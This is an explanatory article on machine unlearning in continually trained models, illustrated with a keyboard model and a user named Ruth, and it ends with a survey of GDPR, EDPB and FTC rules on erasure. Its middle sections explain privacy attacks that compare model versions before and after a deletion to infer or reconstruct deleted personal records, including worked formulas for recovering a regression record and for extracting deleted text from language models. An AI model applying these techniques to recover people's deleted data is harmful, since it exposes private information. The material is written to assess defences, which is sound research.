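Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, kept data that a user might want to withdraw out of the main network until the user chose to keep it. Their example is a robot that helps someone through medical treatment and must later show no sign of having done so. The user labels each task as permanent or temporary. For a temporary task, the system copies its main network, trains only the copy, and stores it with a few replay examples. If the user wants the task forgotten, the system deletes the copy and the examples, and if the user wants to keep it, the system trains the main network to imitate the copy. The removal is exact as long as the main network never replays examples from a temporary task.

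To test this, they trained five models on a sequence that included a task and its deletion, and five on the same sequence without the task. If nothing remained of the task after deletion, the two groups would differ no more than models in the second group differ from one another by chance. On CIFAR-100, the difference between the groups was within 8 per cent of this baseline. With DER++, adapted to delete the task's examples and guess at random on that task, the difference was more than twice the baseline. The new method's final accuracy was 63.9 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for DER++.

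The design needs a full extra network for every temporary task, and it suits a personal robot better than a keyboard model shared by many users. Any of those users may ask for deletion, so all their data would have to be temporary, and the shared model would never learn from it.

*An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* needs much less storage. A network called a hypernetwork generates a separate set of weights for each task from a short code. To delete a task, the developer trains the hypernetwork until that task's code produces random weights, while penalising changes to the weights it generates for other tasks. This requires no old data. On CIFAR-100, each deletion changed accuracy on the other tasks by a total of 0.6 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 to 33 points for six earlier methods. But the shared hypernetwork has trained on the deleted data, and the method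 does not guarantee that every trace is gone.

Several 2026 papers deal with long streams of requests:

- **Image generators:** *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) removes one example at a time and discards the original after each request. Later updates must preserve the earlier deletions without access to those examples.
- **Classifiers:** *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) aims to stop a model from giving deleted examples their original labels again. This is a questionable goal for privacy, because a model that never saw a patient's scan might still classify it correctly, and a deliberate mistake could reveal the deletion.
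- **Language models:** *ICCU* (2026) collects requests, handles them in periodic rounds, and puts rules in the model's context that tell it what to refuse. Such rules alone remove nothing from the weights, and a refusal that applies only to Ruth would itself be a clue.

*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) offers a formal guarantee for a series of deletion requests. Between requests, the company keeps the current model, the remaining data and public statistics such as the size of each request. The guarantee assumes that requests do not depend on the released models. But Ruth might ask for deletion because the keyboard suggested "sclerosis" after her name on her sister's phone. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) allows for this by letting the requester choose each request after seeing the earlier models.

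### When a deletion exposes the record

An attacker can compare versions of a model to find deleted data as well as added data, because the models before and after a deletion differ mainly in one person's data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, queried classifiers before and after retraining them from scratch without one record. For a decision tree that generalised well, an ordinary membership attack on the original model did little better than chance, while comparing the two versions gave an AUC of 0.89. Deleting a person's record could therefore reveal that it had been in the training data, even when the original model alone would not have.

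Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recovered the record itself. They showed that for linear regression

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

Here β⁺ and β⁻ are the weights before and after the deletion, x is the deleted record, α is an unknown number, and C is a matrix describing how the features vary together. The attacker estimates C from public data of the same kind. Suppose the left side is (0.6, 1.0, 0.2), and the last entry belongs to a feature that equals 1 for everyone. Then α is 0.2, and dividing the other entries by it gives the record, (3, 5), much as dividing by the bias gradient recovers an input from a model update.

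This attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly on US census data from three states, although LiRA performed near chance on models of the same kind. The attack also recovered recognisable photographs from simple image classifiers. It also works on a linear layer trained on top of a fixed network, a common design for small medical models, though the attacker must then invert the network's features to recover the original input. The attacker needs both sets of weights, and each test deleted only one record.

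Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, attacked language models. Their method exaggerates the difference between the two versions:

log q = log p_new + w (log p_old − log p_new)

The attacker uses q to choose the next word. Suppose that after "Ruth has", the old model gives "arrived" a probability of 0.10 and "multiple" 0.02, while the new model gives them 0.11 and 0.001. Using the old model alone, the attacker would choose "arrived". With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old² / p_new, which is 0.09 for "arrived" and 0.4 for "multiple", so the attacker chooses "multiple", the word that the deletion made less likely.

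Wu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 invented medical records. It reproduced 14 per cent of the deleted records exactly using the old model alone, 21 per cent using both models, and none using the new model alone. In a test on news articles with a smaller model, where the attacker already knew the first half of each passage, comparing the old and new versions raised the figure from 10 to 22 per cent.

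All three teams used full retraining to remove the data, so better unlearning would not stop these attacks. An imperfect method might even make the comparison less clear to the attacker.

### When later training brings it back

Approximate removal has the opposite weakness, because traces left in the weights can become usable again. The hypernetwork study measured this as relapse, the change in accuracy on a deleted task between its deletion and the end of training. On CIFAR-100, relapse averaged 24 points for one earlier method and 0.5 for the hypernetwork. A rise in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model has recovered personal data, because a model that never saw the task could also improve on it by learning similar tasks. The study did not compare relapse against such a model.

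Language models provide stronger evidence that further training can restore deleted knowledge. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), models answered no questions about the deleted facts correctly after unlearning, but most recovered some of that knowledge after further training on 1,000 ordinary instructions. *BLUR* (2025) found that training on every set of harmless text it tested reversed some of the unlearning, and that text overlapping more with the deleted material reversed more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar sentence structure in the new text and the deleted material as a less obvious cause of this recovery.

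A keyboard's new messages resemble the deleted ones, so weekly training on them may be close to the worst case for restoring deleted data. But these experiments removed facts and scientific knowledge, and a few private sentences may be harder to restore. A company could check this by training the model on invented sentences, deleting them, and testing for them after each later update.

### Whether the defences meet the objections

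Chen and colleagues tested several defences on a model that classifies places in New York by the times of Instagram check-ins.

| Defence | Attack AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Showing only the highest probability | 0.95 |
| Temperature scaling, which softens overconfident probabilities | 0.61 |
| Showing only the answer | 0.55 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4.64 | 0.52 |

Showing only the answer worked well here, but Chen and colleagues note that other attacks can largely recover the probabilities from answers.

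Batching requests helps because other people's deletions partly hide Ruth's. In the same experiment, deleting ten records together lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.84. Deleting ten and adding ten new ones gave an AUC of 0.94. A company with thousands of requests a week could hide each person much better, but a clinic might receive one request a year. The clinic can't wait long for more requests, because the GDPR normally gives it one month to act.

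Withdrawing the old version is again no help against someone who has already saved it or its answers.

When Wu and colleagues added enough noise during training to remove most of their attack's advantage, the model performed barely better on the remaining data than it had before fine-tuning. Mixing in unrelated text ten times the size of the deleted set weakened the attack only slightly.

Certified unlearning doesn't stop an attacker from comparing model versions either. Hu and colleagues define the guarantee by comparing each published model with its own retrained counterpart, and their forgetting method adds no noise before the first deletion request. An attacker can therefore compare a noiseless May version with a noisy June one.

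Of these defences, only user-level differential privacy, applied from the first update and covering every release, addresses both objections, because it limits what comparing versions can reveal and how much about Ruth later training could restore. To protect Ruth this way, the company would have had to start before March. With ε = 1, the model would also meet the certified standard at that ε for one person's deletion without any change, though the bound weakens to about 10 for ten people. Bourtoule and colleagues object that real deletion must leave no influence, however small.

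### What regulators require

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, subject to conditions and exceptions. Regulators have disagreed over whether that right applies to trained models. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, so people can make requests about a system's inputs and outputs but not about the model.

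The EDPB was more cautious in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. The experiments above suggest that testing only the latest version could miss some of those means.

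The opinion also covers models that companies trained unlawfully. Authorities can impose fines, restrict the use of a model, or order a company to erase the unlawfully processed data. If erasing only that data is not possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. The opinion does not set a technical standard for unlearning, so a company that chooses an approximate method has to show that the method is sufficient.

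Over 2025, as part of the EDPB's later work, 32 authorities examined how 764 organisations handle erasure in practice. *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, concludes that many fall short. Organisations that struggle to erase backups are unlikely to be ready to track one person's influence through a series of models.

The strongest precedents in the United States come from the Federal Trade Commission, which has ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo app that had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders punish unlawful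 conduct but do not give individuals a general right to have a model deleted. California has moved closer to such a right with a 2024 law under which personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

An order to delete a model has a much wider effect when the model learns continually. The Everalbum order covered models developed even partly with the data in question. For a keyboard model, the same wording would cover every snapshot since the first unlawfully collected message, because each snapshot was trained from the previous one. The company could return to a checkpoint from before that message if it had kept one. Otherwise, it would have to start again.
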